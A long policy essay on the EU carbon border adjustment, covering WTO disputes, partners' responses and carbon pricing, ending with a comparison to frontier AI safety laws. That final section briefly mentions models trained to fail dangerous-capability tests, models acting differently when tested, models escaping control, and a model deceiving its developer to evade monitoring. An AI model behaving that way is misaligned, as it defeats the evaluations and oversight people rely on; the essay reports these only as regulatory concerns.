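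Suppose two foreign mills each emit 1.4 tonnes of CO2 and pay their government 28 euros for every tonne of steel they make. The first pays this as a carbon tax of 20 euros per tonne of CO2, and the second pays it as an excise on coal. The importer can deduct 28 euros per tonne for the first mill's steel but nothing for the second's. The leakage argument does not explain this difference, because both payments raise the mills' costs by the same amount.

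The EU could object that its own producers pay fuel taxes too, but that is a reason to subtract those taxes from the credit, as Boute proposes, rather than refuse any credit. It could also object that governments often introduced fuel taxes for reasons other than protecting the climate, but the Appellate Body's standard concerns how well a policy works, and a fuel tax gives a mill the same reason to burn less coal whatever the government's motive.

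If the EU lost a trade case over its refusal to credit fuel taxes, it would probably lose little revenue, because heavy industry pays little fuel tax in many countries. The EU could also subtract fossil fuel subsidies when calculating the deduction, which might leave some exporters with a smaller deduction than they have now.

### The Paris Agreement

Critics also say that CBAM undermines countries' freedom under the Paris Agreement to choose their own climate policies, because it rewards those that copy the EU. The treaty does not favour carbon pricing over regulation. Boute notes that the EU has openly described CBAM as a tool to push other countries towards stricter climate measures, and hopes it will lead to global carbon pricing.

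But a country that prefers standards can keep them, and its exporters still benefit from their lower emissions. The treaty also gives no one a right to enter the European market free of charge. Exporting countries feel pressure to price carbon mostly because the revenue goes to the EU unless they collect it first.

The objection about differing responsibilities is stronger. The Paris Agreement and the 1992 UN climate convention recognise that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and that richer countries should take the lead. The Commission mentioned this principle when it proposed CBAM, but the regulation does not distinguish between rich and poor countries. An aluminium smelter in Mozambique, one of the world's least developed countries, faces the same certificate price as one in Canada. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism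 (CBAM)* describes this as the charge's main legal weakness and recommends better treatment for the least developed countries.

Trade law makes that recommendation harder to carry out. Boute warns that a discount for some countries could itself breach WTO rules. The WTO lets members give developing countries lower tariffs, but it is uncertain whether this covers a carbon charge. A discount would also weaken the protection against leakage, because producers could move to the countries that received the discount.

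WTO panels enforce only WTO agreements, so a panel could not rule that the EU had breached the Paris Agreement. But it could use the treaty to interpret GATT, as the Appellate Body used environmental treaties in the 1998 turtle case. It might then conclude that the same conditions do not prevail in rich and poor countries. The Appellate Body also ruled in the turtle case that applying one rule to countries in different conditions can be discriminatory, so the EU might then have to justify charging rich and poor countries the same price.

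### Russia's complaint

Russia brought the first formal WTO challenge to CBAM in May 2025. The EU refused to hold consultations, normally the first stage of a dispute, and on 24 July 2026 it blocked Russia's first request for a panel. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, published by its diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), the EU said it had effectively suspended its WTO obligations to Russia because of the war in Ukraine, and assured other countries that it had designed CBAM to be non-discriminatory.

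A WTO member can block a panel only once. According to dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026), a second request sets one up automatically, which happened on 25 September. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU will take part in the proceedings but communicate only with the panel, not with Russia.

A WTO panel can decide only the claims in the request that established it, so this panel will rule on the refusal to credit regulation only if Russia's request challenged it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM* (2025) that Russia listed several measures in its original complaint but did not have to keep to that list when it asked for a panel. The panel could still avoid some questions about CBAM if the EU relied on GATT's exception for security interests.

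Russia has also challenged EU industry's free allowances. Garg explains that the EU decides which sectors are at risk of leakage by combining their emissions intensity with their trade intensity, which depends partly on exports. Russia says this makes free allocation a subsidy conditional on exporting, which WTO law prohibits outright. The claim looks fairly weak, because imports also count towards trade intensity, and a plant gets its allowances whether it sells its steel in Germany or Brazil. If the claim succeeded, the EU would have to change the free allocation that CBAM is gradually replacing.

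bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026) lists eighteen other WTO members that have reserved the right to take part as third parties. They include China, India, Brazil and the United States, as well as Norway and Switzerland, which would have the most to lose from a ruling against the exemption for linked systems. Third parties can submit arguments but cannot add claims of their own. None of them appears to have filed a separate WTO complaint against CBAM. Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reports that the United States is separately investigating whether the charge is a trade barrier.

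### No working court of appeal

Even a clear ruling from the panel might not settle the matter. A WTO panel's report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot do so while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. The losing side can therefore prevent a binding ruling by appealing.

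The EU and the United States have both done this recently. The EU appealed in September 2025 after losing a case about its duties on Indonesian biodiesel (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025). Indonesia had used the same tactic against the EU in 2022 in a dispute over nickel ore. In February 2026 the United States appealed a report on its clean-energy tax credits in a case China had brought (SUFE, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, 2026).

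The Appellate Body's vacancies are unlikely to be filled soon. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November a group of 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that they be filled, and the United States again refused. American officials say the Appellate Body repeatedly created obligations that members had never agreed to. Members have discussed making panel reports final, which would end the tactic of blocking a ruling by appealing it, but they have not agreed to this.

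If the panel found against CBAM, the EU could appeal and carry on charging. Russia could also appeal if it lost. A well-argued panel report would still influence other governments and later panels, and the EU would find it awkward to ignore one after saying it was taking part out of support for the multilateral trading system. But Russia would gain little from winning, because the EU has said Russia can't rely on WTO rules for better access to the EU market while the war continues.

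Some other countries could get a final ruling. The EU, China, Brazil and several dozen other WTO members have joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators, rather than the Appellate Body, hear appeals in disputes among themselves. Russia, India and the United States have not joined. If China or Brazil challenged the refusal to credit regulation or fuel taxes, the EU would already be committed to accepting the arbitrators' decision. A defeat would not necessarily end CBAM. The EU could widen the deduction and keep the charge, much as the United States rewrote its turtle guidelines and kept the import ban.

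## How trading partners responded to the rule

Apart from Russia, governments have responded to CBAM mostly by negotiating with the EU or by changing their own policies. According to the Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, trading partners mainly complain that the charge favours countries that choose carbon pricing over other ways of cutting emissions. But the large exporters mostly asked for an exemption, simpler procedures or recognition of their own carbon price. Only the United States came close to asking for credit for regulation.

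### What governments asked for and what they got

The first protests were collective, and they did not change the charge. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union's CBAM*, recount that Brazil, South Africa, India and China asked in December 2023 for the UN climate summit to discuss "unilateral and coercive" trade measures such as CBAM. Two months later, at a WTO conference, a group of developing countries called on governments to "refrain from unilateral protectionism disguised as environmental measures". According to Harvard's Belfer Center, border carbon charges reached the agenda of the 2024 climate summit as a subject for consultation.

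The United States has no national carbon price, so its exporters have little to deduct. In October 2021 it agreed with the EU to negotiate an arrangement on low-carbon steel and aluminium within two years. American negotiators proposed tariffs that would rise with the metal's carbon intensity and be lower or zero between members. This would have rewarded clean American mills regardless of which policy had made them clean. But those mills would still have paid no carbon price at home, and EU officials doubted that the tariffs would comply with WTO rules. The two sides missed their deadline in October 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration raised its tariffs on European steel and aluminium to 50%.

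The Trump administration then asked for flexibility. In a joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, the Commission noted American concerns about small and medium-sized businesses and promised to work on further flexibility in applying CBAM. It also pointed to the 50-tonne exemption, which applies to imports from every country. The Commission did not promise to credit American regulation. The United States has since begun investigating CBAM as a possible trade barrier, which suggests the promise did not satisfy the administration.

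Some American lawmakers have proposed a test much like the EU's. The Clean Competition Act, a bill for an American border charge, would recognise foreign "policies which impose explicit costs", according to Mehling and colleagues.

India put a lot of effort into CBAM in its trade negotiations with the EU, which ended on 27 January 2026, but got no exemption. Argus Media's *EU-India FTA leaves CBAM untouched* (2026) quotes the Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, as saying that the EU had made no commitment to change the charge or treat India more favourably than others. An Indian official quoted in the Millennium Post said that any relaxation the EU grants another country will automatically apply to Indian exporters, and that India may rebalance the deal if CBAM undermines its benefits. The World Trade Institute's *India - EU Free Trade Agreement* points out that the promise to extend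 relaxations helps India only if the EU grants one to another country.

The EU-India trade deal has an annex on CBAM. CarbonCopy's *The EU-India FTA* reports that the two sides agreed to cooperate on recognising India's carbon pricing and to exchange information for setting default values. They will also explore mutual recognition of the bodies that accredit verifiers. Outlook Business' *India–EU Seal ‘Mother of All' FTAs, But CBAM Remains* reports that the EU separately promised India 500 million euros in climate support. The Pioneer's *India-EU pact builds safety net against carbon tax* (2026) reports that in July, officials still expected to sign the deal later in the year and bring it into force in 2027.

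India's most useful gain, EU recognition of its credit trading scheme, came from outside the trade deal. In July 2026, Shukla and Shandilya argued in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* that the scheme might not qualify for the deduction at all. By 12 October, when Indian and EU officials agreed to keep discussing recognition (IANS, *India, EU agree to continue talks on CBAM issue*, 2026), India had set emissions targets for 490 industrial units. Five weeks later, the Commission included the scheme in its list of recognised systems.

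IANS's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026) reports that Indian officials have also sought benchmarks that better reflect the country's energy mix. India relies heavily on coal, so such benchmarks would probably allow its plants more emissions than plants elsewhere. This is closer to asking for different treatment than to asking for credit for regulation.

China proposed talks at the WTO in 2023 on environmental measures that affect trade, but it also extended its emissions trading system from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium. Turkey designed its system around CBAM from the start. In its economic programme for 2024 to 2026, quoted by Mehling and colleagues, it promised a trading system "in a structure compatible with" the EU's charge. Both countries' systems are now on the Commission's list, although China's free allowances earn no deduction.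 Brazil joined the 2023 protest and a year later passed a law creating a national trading system, but its companies do not have to buy allowances yet.

The EU has left little room for special deals. Moreschi and Medinilla wrote in *CBAM turns inward* (October 2026) that the planned reform would explicitly limit exemptions through trade agreements. A government that wants a lower charge on its exports therefore has to reduce its exporters' emissions or make them pay for carbon at home.

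### Why a carbon price keeps revenue at home

A foreign government that taxes carbon collects money that would otherwise go to the EU. If it regulates emissions instead, the EU still charges for the remaining emissions, which came to 105 euros per tonne of steel in the earlier example of a plant under a standard.

*How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum*, a report from the American research institute Resources for the Future, illustrates this motive with Mozambique, which sent more than 95% of its aluminium to the EU in 2019. If Mozambique charged its smelter the EU carbon price, the company would pay about the same in total, but the money would go to Mozambique's treasury.

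The report adds that customers in the importing country usually bear most of a tariff through higher prices. If that holds for CBAM, European buyers already pay much of the charge, and a foreign carbon tax sends that money to the producing country instead of the EU budget. This makes the tax more attractive to a finance ministry than an ordinary tax on industry.

The motive is much weaker for a country that sells little to the EU. Suppose a country's plants make 100 tonnes of steel, emitting 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, and the government taxes carbon at 75 euros per tonne of CO2. It collects 10,500 euros. If 95 tonnes of the steel go to the EU, the EU would otherwise have collected 9,975 euros of that. If only one tonne does, the EU would have collected 105 euros, and the other 10,395 are a new cost for producers and their other customers.

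Most countries are closer to the second case. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026) estimate that CBAM in its current form raises the cost of exports to the EU by about 0.04% on average and 1.2% for the most affected country, although the increase is much higher for some steel and aluminium suppliers. Costs as small as these national figures are unlikely, on their own, to persuade a large economy to price carbon throughout its industry.

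CBAM can also change the domestic debate over carbon pricing. Resources for the Future suggests that a government that already wants a carbon price can blame the EU for it and tell exporters they will pay either way. Mehling and colleagues expect trade ministries and industries that used to oppose carbon pricing to become more willing to accept it. This could make a difference even where little revenue is at stake.

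### Whether CBAM spread carbon pricing

Fischer and Mehling (2026), in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM*, report that the number of carbon pricing instruments outside the EU rose from 32 in 2019, when the EU announced CBAM, to 57 in August 2025. They add that new systems in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam, and the extension of China's system to industry, could bring a further 12.5% of global emissions under a carbon price. Imports covered by CBAM account for at most 0.6% of global emissions. If CBAM caused even a small part of this expansion, its effect on other countries' policies could matter more for the climate than the charge does.

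The count is weak evidence on its own. It gives a carbon tax in one Mexican state the same weight as China's national market. It also includes the UK's trading system, which was set up in 2021 because Britain had left the EU. The number of instruments was already rising before 2019, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

Mehling and colleagues projected the 12.5% figure in 2024. They assumed that the new systems would cover cement, chemicals and metals, plus electricity generation everywhere except China, whose system already covered power stations. Some of these systems have not yet charged anyone.

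Resources for the Future counted 44 advances in carbon pricing or border measures in 37 countries between January 2019 and July 2024, though some were only discussions that no official source had confirmed. It also searched news coverage in places that had no carbon price in July 2019, excluding the United States. Mentions of carbon pricing and border charges there roughly quadrupled, with jumps at each major step in CBAM's progress, while total news coverage did not rise in the same way. In the United States, interest peaked around the same dates but then fell back. The timing suggests that CBAM prompted discussion of carbon pricing, but it does not show that CBAM led governments to adopt it.

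In *Carbon pricing beyond borders*, Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy (2026) used data on 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and found that countries that depend more on exporting CBAM goods to the EU became more likely to adopt carbon pricing after the EU announced the charge in 2019. On average, a one-percentage-point increase in this exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2 percent. The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

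Countries more exposed to CBAM moved faster on carbon pricing. This is the best statistical evidence so far that the rule influenced them, because a general worldwide trend would not explain the difference. But more exposed countries also tend to have other ties to Europe. Turkey, Ukraine and the Balkan countries sell a lot to the EU and are candidates to join it, which would eventually require them to adopt its climate laws. A study of carbon price adoption also can't show whether the resulting prices are high enough to matter.

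Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz (2026), in *The potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to foster climate cooperation*, used a simulation instead of past data. They combined a trade model of 43 countries and 56 sectors with a game in which each government chooses between facing the charge and joining a coalition that prices carbon. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) gives the main results for an EU carbon price of 100 dollars per tonne:

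| Scenario | Fall in global emissions (million tonnes of CO2 a year) |
|---|---|
| EU carbon price without CBAM | 305 |
| EU carbon price with CBAM | 399 |
| EU carbon price with CBAM, and other countries free to join | 691 |

In the model, CBAM prevents 94 million tonnes of emissions by reducing leakage and another 292 million by bringing other countries into the coalition. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan join, but China would join only if the carbon price were below 20 dollars. The main result held under many assumptions, but the size of the coalition depended heavily on how easily buyers switch between suppliers in different countries.

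The simulation shows that joining could be in a country's interest, but not that any country has joined for that reason. Canada, Japan and South Korea priced carbon before the EU announced CBAM, although at well below 100 dollars for most of their industry. In a 2024 version of the paper, Beaufils and colleagues found that even a much broader CBAM would not lead China, India or Russia to join. Yet China and India have since extended or introduced carbon pricing in heavy industry. Their prices are low, apparently below the level the model assumes, and most plants have little to pay.

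CBAM probably sped up existing plans more often than it prompted new ones. The World Bank alone had spent well over 100 million dollars helping countries prepare for carbon pricing, as Mehling and colleagues note, and China had planned to include heavy industry in its national market before the EU announced anything. Turkey is the clearest case of direct influence, because its government put the connection in writing. Elsewhere the evidence is mainly timing and officials' remarks, and nobody has a good estimate of how many of the 25 additional instruments would exist without CBAM.

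### What remains after free allocation

Prices in many of the new systems are low, and most plants pay them on only a small share of their emissions. Fischer and Mehling write that market prices in the emerging economies are typically well below the EU's, and that average prices after free allocation and other concessions can approach zero. Before the charge began, the World Bank put carbon prices in the older schemes of Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine at less than 20 dollars per tonne.

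If allowances cost 10 euros per tonne of CO2 and a plant gets 95% of what it needs free, it pays an average of 50 cents per tonne, compared with 75 euros at the EU border. Its exports are still almost fully exposed to CBAM, and its government keeps almost none of the revenue.

The plant still saves 10 euros for each tonne it avoids, but only if allowances are scarce enough to hold their price, officials catch plants that underreport, and cutting emissions doesn't reduce a plant's future free allocation. If any of these conditions fails, the official price may have little effect on what the plant does.

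A carbon pricing system that starts weak can improve, as the EU's own did, though it took more than ten years of reforms to work reliably. A new system also establishes verified emissions data, a registry and a legal duty for emitters to pay, which make it easier for a government to charge more later. But much of the recent expansion has so far produced new institutions without a substantial price on carbon.

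### Three ways to close the price gap

Fischer and Mehling think the EU should let countries with low carbon prices keep more of the money. They argue that the EU designed CBAM to prevent leakage rather than raise revenue, and that taking money from poorer countries conflicts with its promises of climate finance. They propose three ways for a country that already has a compulsory carbon price to charge a higher one on goods it sells to the EU.

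One response is to set a high carbon price, give industry free allowances, and withdraw them for exports to the EU. Suppose a plant emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, gets free allowances for 1.8 tonnes, and faces a carbon price of 40 euros at home and 75 in the EU. For each tonne of steel, the plant pays 8 euros at home and, once the EU's own free allocation has ended, its importer pays 142. If the government withdraws the free allowances, the plant pays 80 euros and the importer 70. The total is 150 euros either way, but the withdrawal moves 72 euros from the EU to the producing country.

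This works best for plants that export most of their output. The Commission's May draft measured free allocation for the plant as a whole. If a plant sold a tenth of its steel to the EU and lost its free allowances only for that tenth, its average payment would be 15.20 euros per tonne of steel. The importer could presumably deduct only that average, although the plant had paid 80 euros per tonne on the exported steel. The total carbon cost of that steel would be almost 215 euros per tonne, far more than if the government had done nothing.

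Exporters could also buy carbon credits beyond what their government requires and deduct the cost. Fischer and Mehling consider this the weakest option for spreading carbon pricing. The May draft counted only credits that companies use to meet a domestic obligation. Moreschi and Medinilla report that the Council and the Parliament later rejected the Commission's proposal to write international credits into the CBAM law.

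The simplest option is to let exporters overpay. A steelmaker could pay more carbon tax than it owes, or buy more allowances than it needs, and its importer would deduct the extra. In a trading system, the added demand might also raise the price of allowances and so encourage other plants to cut emissions. But there might not be enough allowances for sale in a small market.

Fischer and Mehling rate the options as follows:

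| Option | Spread of carbon pricing | Revenue kept at home | Protection against leakage | Administrative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take back free allowances or rebates | Strong | High | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
| Buy extra credits | Weak to moderate | Partial | Moderate | High |
| Overpay tax or buy extra allowances | Moderate to strong | High | Moderate to strong | Low to moderate |

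The ratings for spreading carbon pricing look too high. A government that can collect the full EU price on exports while charging 2 euros per tonne of CO2 at home has no revenue motive to raise the domestic price. Fischer and Mehling warn that a price on exports alone would not stop leakage, because a producer's costs across all its output determine whether it can displace European steel. They suggest gradually tightening limits on top-up payments, which would help if the EU were willing to enforce them.

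The legal position is also uncertain. They prefer compulsory top-ups because the Commission recognises only binding schemes. They also want the Commission to clarify that a scheme may charge exporters more, because it requires schemes to treat the operators in a sector without discrimination.

None of the three options would help a country that relies on standards, because each raises the amount paid under an existing carbon price. A government with strict regulation but no carbon price would first have to introduce one.

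### A lower price for the poorest countries

The least developed countries, a UN category of 44 mostly African and Asian states, are in the weakest position. They have about 14% of the world's people but produced about 1.1% of its CO2 from fossil fuels and industry in 2019, as Fischer and Mehling note. Many lack the staff and institutions to run a carbon market. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), by researchers who worked on the adoption study, reports that lower-income countries have barely responded to CBAM.

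In May 2026 members of the European Parliament proposed recognising that these countries lack the capacity to comply and should have lighter obligations. Mohammed Chahim, who was steering the reform in the Parliament's environment committee, also saw a case for recognising other forms of carbon pricing in these countries, but wanted a thorough assessment first. The Commission's May draft had no exception for these countries.

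Fischer and Mehling discuss an exception based on a lower "deemed" price. If a certificate cost 80 euros, the EU might treat a least developed country as having met its obligation with a carbon price of 20 euros. A plant there that emitted 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel would pay 28 euros at home for each tonne of steel, and its importer would owe nothing instead of the remaining 84 euros. The deemed price would rise over time. A country unable to set up a carbon price could let its exporters buy approved credits instead, ideally from projects within its borders.

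The idea resembles a 2021 proposal by IMF staff for minimum carbon prices of $75 per tonne in advanced economies, $50 in middle-income emerging economies and $25 in low-income ones. Governments would agree on those levels among themselves, whereas under CBAM the EU would set them alone and have to defend them to countries just above an income cutoff.

India might also claim the lower price, because its trade deal entitles it to any relaxation the EU grants other countries, unless the final text makes an exception for the poorest countries. Extending the lower price to India would cost the EU much more revenue and weaken the protection against carbon leakage.

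CBAM may also treat poor countries less harshly than its critics think. In *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, Clausing, Colmer and colleagues used data on individual steel and aluminium plants and found that emissions per tonne do not depend on a country's income. Their trade model suggests that border charges mostly do not burden lower-income countries disproportionately. But a clean plant in a poor country still needs a verifier to prove it is clean, and its government still needs a carbon price to collect the revenue itself. So even a country that bears a modest cost overall can have good reason to want a simpler scheme.

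### Rewarding the form of a policy

Critics can read the same evidence as showing that the EU rewards the form of a climate policy more than its strength. Mehling and colleagues report that Uruguay converted existing fuel excise taxes into a carbon price. A change like that can make a payment deductible without making anyone pay more or emit less. The near-zero average prices in the new trading systems also support this reading.

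Governments may also choose an instrument they are poorly equipped to run. Emissions trading needs reliable measurement, a working market and officials who can resist pressure to hand out too many allowances. A country with few trained officials might cut more emissions by enforcing a simple standard on its largest plants. The OECD forum's review of past policies supports this concern, since it pointed to enforcement and administrative capacity rather than the type of instrument.

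There is less evidence that CBAM has caused such mistakes. The poorest countries, which would find carbon markets hardest to run, have mostly not tried to set them up. Nobody appears to have shown that a government abandoned an effective standard to qualify for the deduction. A government can also keep its standard and tax the remaining emissions.

An empty scheme also saves an exporter little money, and far less than strong regulation does. In the earlier examples, a baseline-and-credit system that cost a plant 1 euro took 1 euro off an EU bill of 150 euros, while a standard that cut the plant's verified emissions to 1.4 tonnes took off 45 euros.

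The critics have a stronger case about government revenue. A government that has already imposed the standard can collect the remaining 105 euros only by adding a carbon price, however well the standard works. That is a reason to add one, and it may be a good reason for a country able to administer it. A country that can't administer a carbon price loses the money even if its plants are as clean as Europe's.

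## What AI safety rules have in place of emissions and a price

The EU, California and New York regulate the most capable AI models through what climate officials would call non-price policies. They require developers to assess dangers, document their work, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, and they can fine a developer that doesn't comply. None of them charges developers for the risk their models create, so a country that copied the EU's carbon rule and credited only an explicit price would give developers no credit for following these rules.

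### What the laws require of developers

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the law presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk.

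The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which took effect in August 2025, requires the developer to evaluate such a model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and secure the model against cyberattack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists technical documentation, which every general-purpose model needs. The Act covers foreign developers that put models on the EU market, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this rule.

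California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The developer decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to need safeguards, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

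New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought the law into line with California's and gave New York's financial regulator broad powers to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register.

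| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for each later violation |

Enforcement in New York is only beginning. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the office responsible had just hired its first full-time employee. In November the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

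Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of each large developer (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

New York charges large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of administering the law. If administration cost 10 million dollars a year and five companies shared it equally, each would pay 2 million, however dangerous its models were. CBAM accepts a foreign payment only if it is calculated on greenhouse gases. Under a similar test for AI, New York's fee would not count, because the state calculates it from its own expenses.

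### The carbon formula applied to AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI safety rules with CBAM's deduction, so the one here is an inference from the two sets of laws. The closest published comparison, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026), proposes tradable permits for training compute but does not discuss border charges.

A steel importer's bill is (E − F) × P − C. The same charge on a foreign AI model would be:

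charge = (R − F) × P − C

R is the risk the model creates, F is the risk that domestic developers may create for free, P is the price of a unit of risk, and C is what the developer has already paid for its risk at home.

The EU takes P from the auctions at which its own plants buy allowances. Domestic AI developers don't buy allowances for risk, so there is no such price. A legislature could invent one, but charging it only to foreign developers would discriminate against them. As long as domestic developers pay nothing, equal treatment requires F to cover all of a foreign model's risk, so the charge is zero. C is also zero, because foreign governments don't charge for risk either.

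Governments could supply P and C by passing a law, but R is harder because nobody knows how to measure it. California's definition of catastrophic risk gives a rough idea of what R would have to include. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

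Suppose one expert puts the chance that an AI model causes a billion dollars of damage this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 100. The expected damage is $100,000 on the first estimate and $10 million on the second. Two verifiers who disagreed that much about a steel mill's emissions could check its fuel bills to see who was wrong, but no comparable record exists for an AI model.

Christoph would use compute as the unit. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and sell permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

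If two countries adopted this scheme, a deduction like CBAM's would be possible. Suppose a foreign developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations and permits cost 10 million dollars per 10²⁶ in both countries. Its home evaluators set the multiplier at 0.5, so it pays 10 million dollars. Evaluators in the importing country set it at 1.5, so the charge there is 30 million dollars before the deduction and 20 million after. The deduction is easy to calculate from payment records, but the charge also depends on the multiplier of 1.5, which the evaluators could defend only if they had a reliable way to measure risk.

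### Compliance cost and training compute

A measure can replace emissions (E) only if it falls when regulation makes a model less dangerous and developers cannot easily fake it.

Compliance cost is what a developer spends on tests, security and paperwork, plus what it loses to delays. As with steel, a company can exaggerate this cost, for example by listing ordinary security staff as a cost of the law. Officials can't observe what the company would have spent without the law. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law's extra cost to them may be small, even though it stops them from quietly dropping the practice.

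Cost is also a poor guide to risk. If one developer spends 2 million dollars on a set of tests and another spends 20 million on the same tests, the extra spending does not make the second developer's model safer. A ban on releasing a dangerous model could cost its developer billions in lost sales, but nobody could audit that figure.

Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Christoph points out that cloud providers already meter and bill it, so it is far easier to verify than risk. But Christoph acknowledges that a developer could split its training into runs that each stay below a threshold. A developer could also train a small model on a large one's answers. California closes one gap by adding the compute later used to fine-tune a model, or train it further, to the original total.

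A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. That is well below California's threshold, though still above the EU's. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Training compute also omits inference, the computing a model does after its release. A developer can often get better results from the same model by running it longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage.

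Compute is a poor measure of risk mainly because safety work doesn't reduce it. Suppose a government requires extra safety training that adds 1% to a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If compute replaced E in the formula, the developer would be charged 1% more for making its model safer. Compute is better suited to deciding which models need attention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes compute and similar thresholds as an "initial filter" for regulation.

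### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators can test, for instance, whether a model can break into a protected computer network or help a novice grow a dangerous virus. These tests measure the potential for harm more directly than compute does. If evaluators leave the developer's safeguards on, the results should also improve when a law leads the developer to strengthen those safeguards.

Developers normally want high test scores, but on these tests they want low ones. They can lower a score by giving the model little time, few attempts or no tools, or by training it to fail questions that resemble the test. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

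Even an honest score depends heavily on how evaluators count successes. Suppose a model gets 97% of a test's questions right on a single try, but only 86% when it has to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The same model fails 3% of the questions by the first count and 14% by the second, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to choose between the two.

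The right measure depends on the danger. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack on 10% of attempts, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. Someone following a model's instructions for making a weapon may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the model's consistency matters more. Safeguards have to be extremely consistent, because a model that refuses a harmful request 98% of the time has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 50 independent attempts.

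Scores from different tests also don't add up to a single figure for risk. There is no agreed way to weigh a 10% success rate in hacking against a 30% score in virology. The same score means more danger if anyone can download the model than if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider the model's number of users and its access to tools, as well as evaluations of what it can do.

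In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose that developers submit models to a regulator, which rejects those below a minimum standard and rewards those that comply better than their competitors. They found that this raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler schemes. But the regulator must be able to score reliably how well each model complies, and someone would first have to work out how to do that for catastrophic risks.

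### Incident reports and fines

Incident rates measure harm that has already happened, so they are useful for frequent accidents but not for catastrophes, which should be too rare to count. If 20 models went a year without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per model per year, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, officials would need about 3,000 incident-free model-years, and the models would have changed completely by then.

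The legal definitions of a critical safety incident leave out many near misses. In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) counts only if it causes death or injury. Both states do count some cases without injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk.

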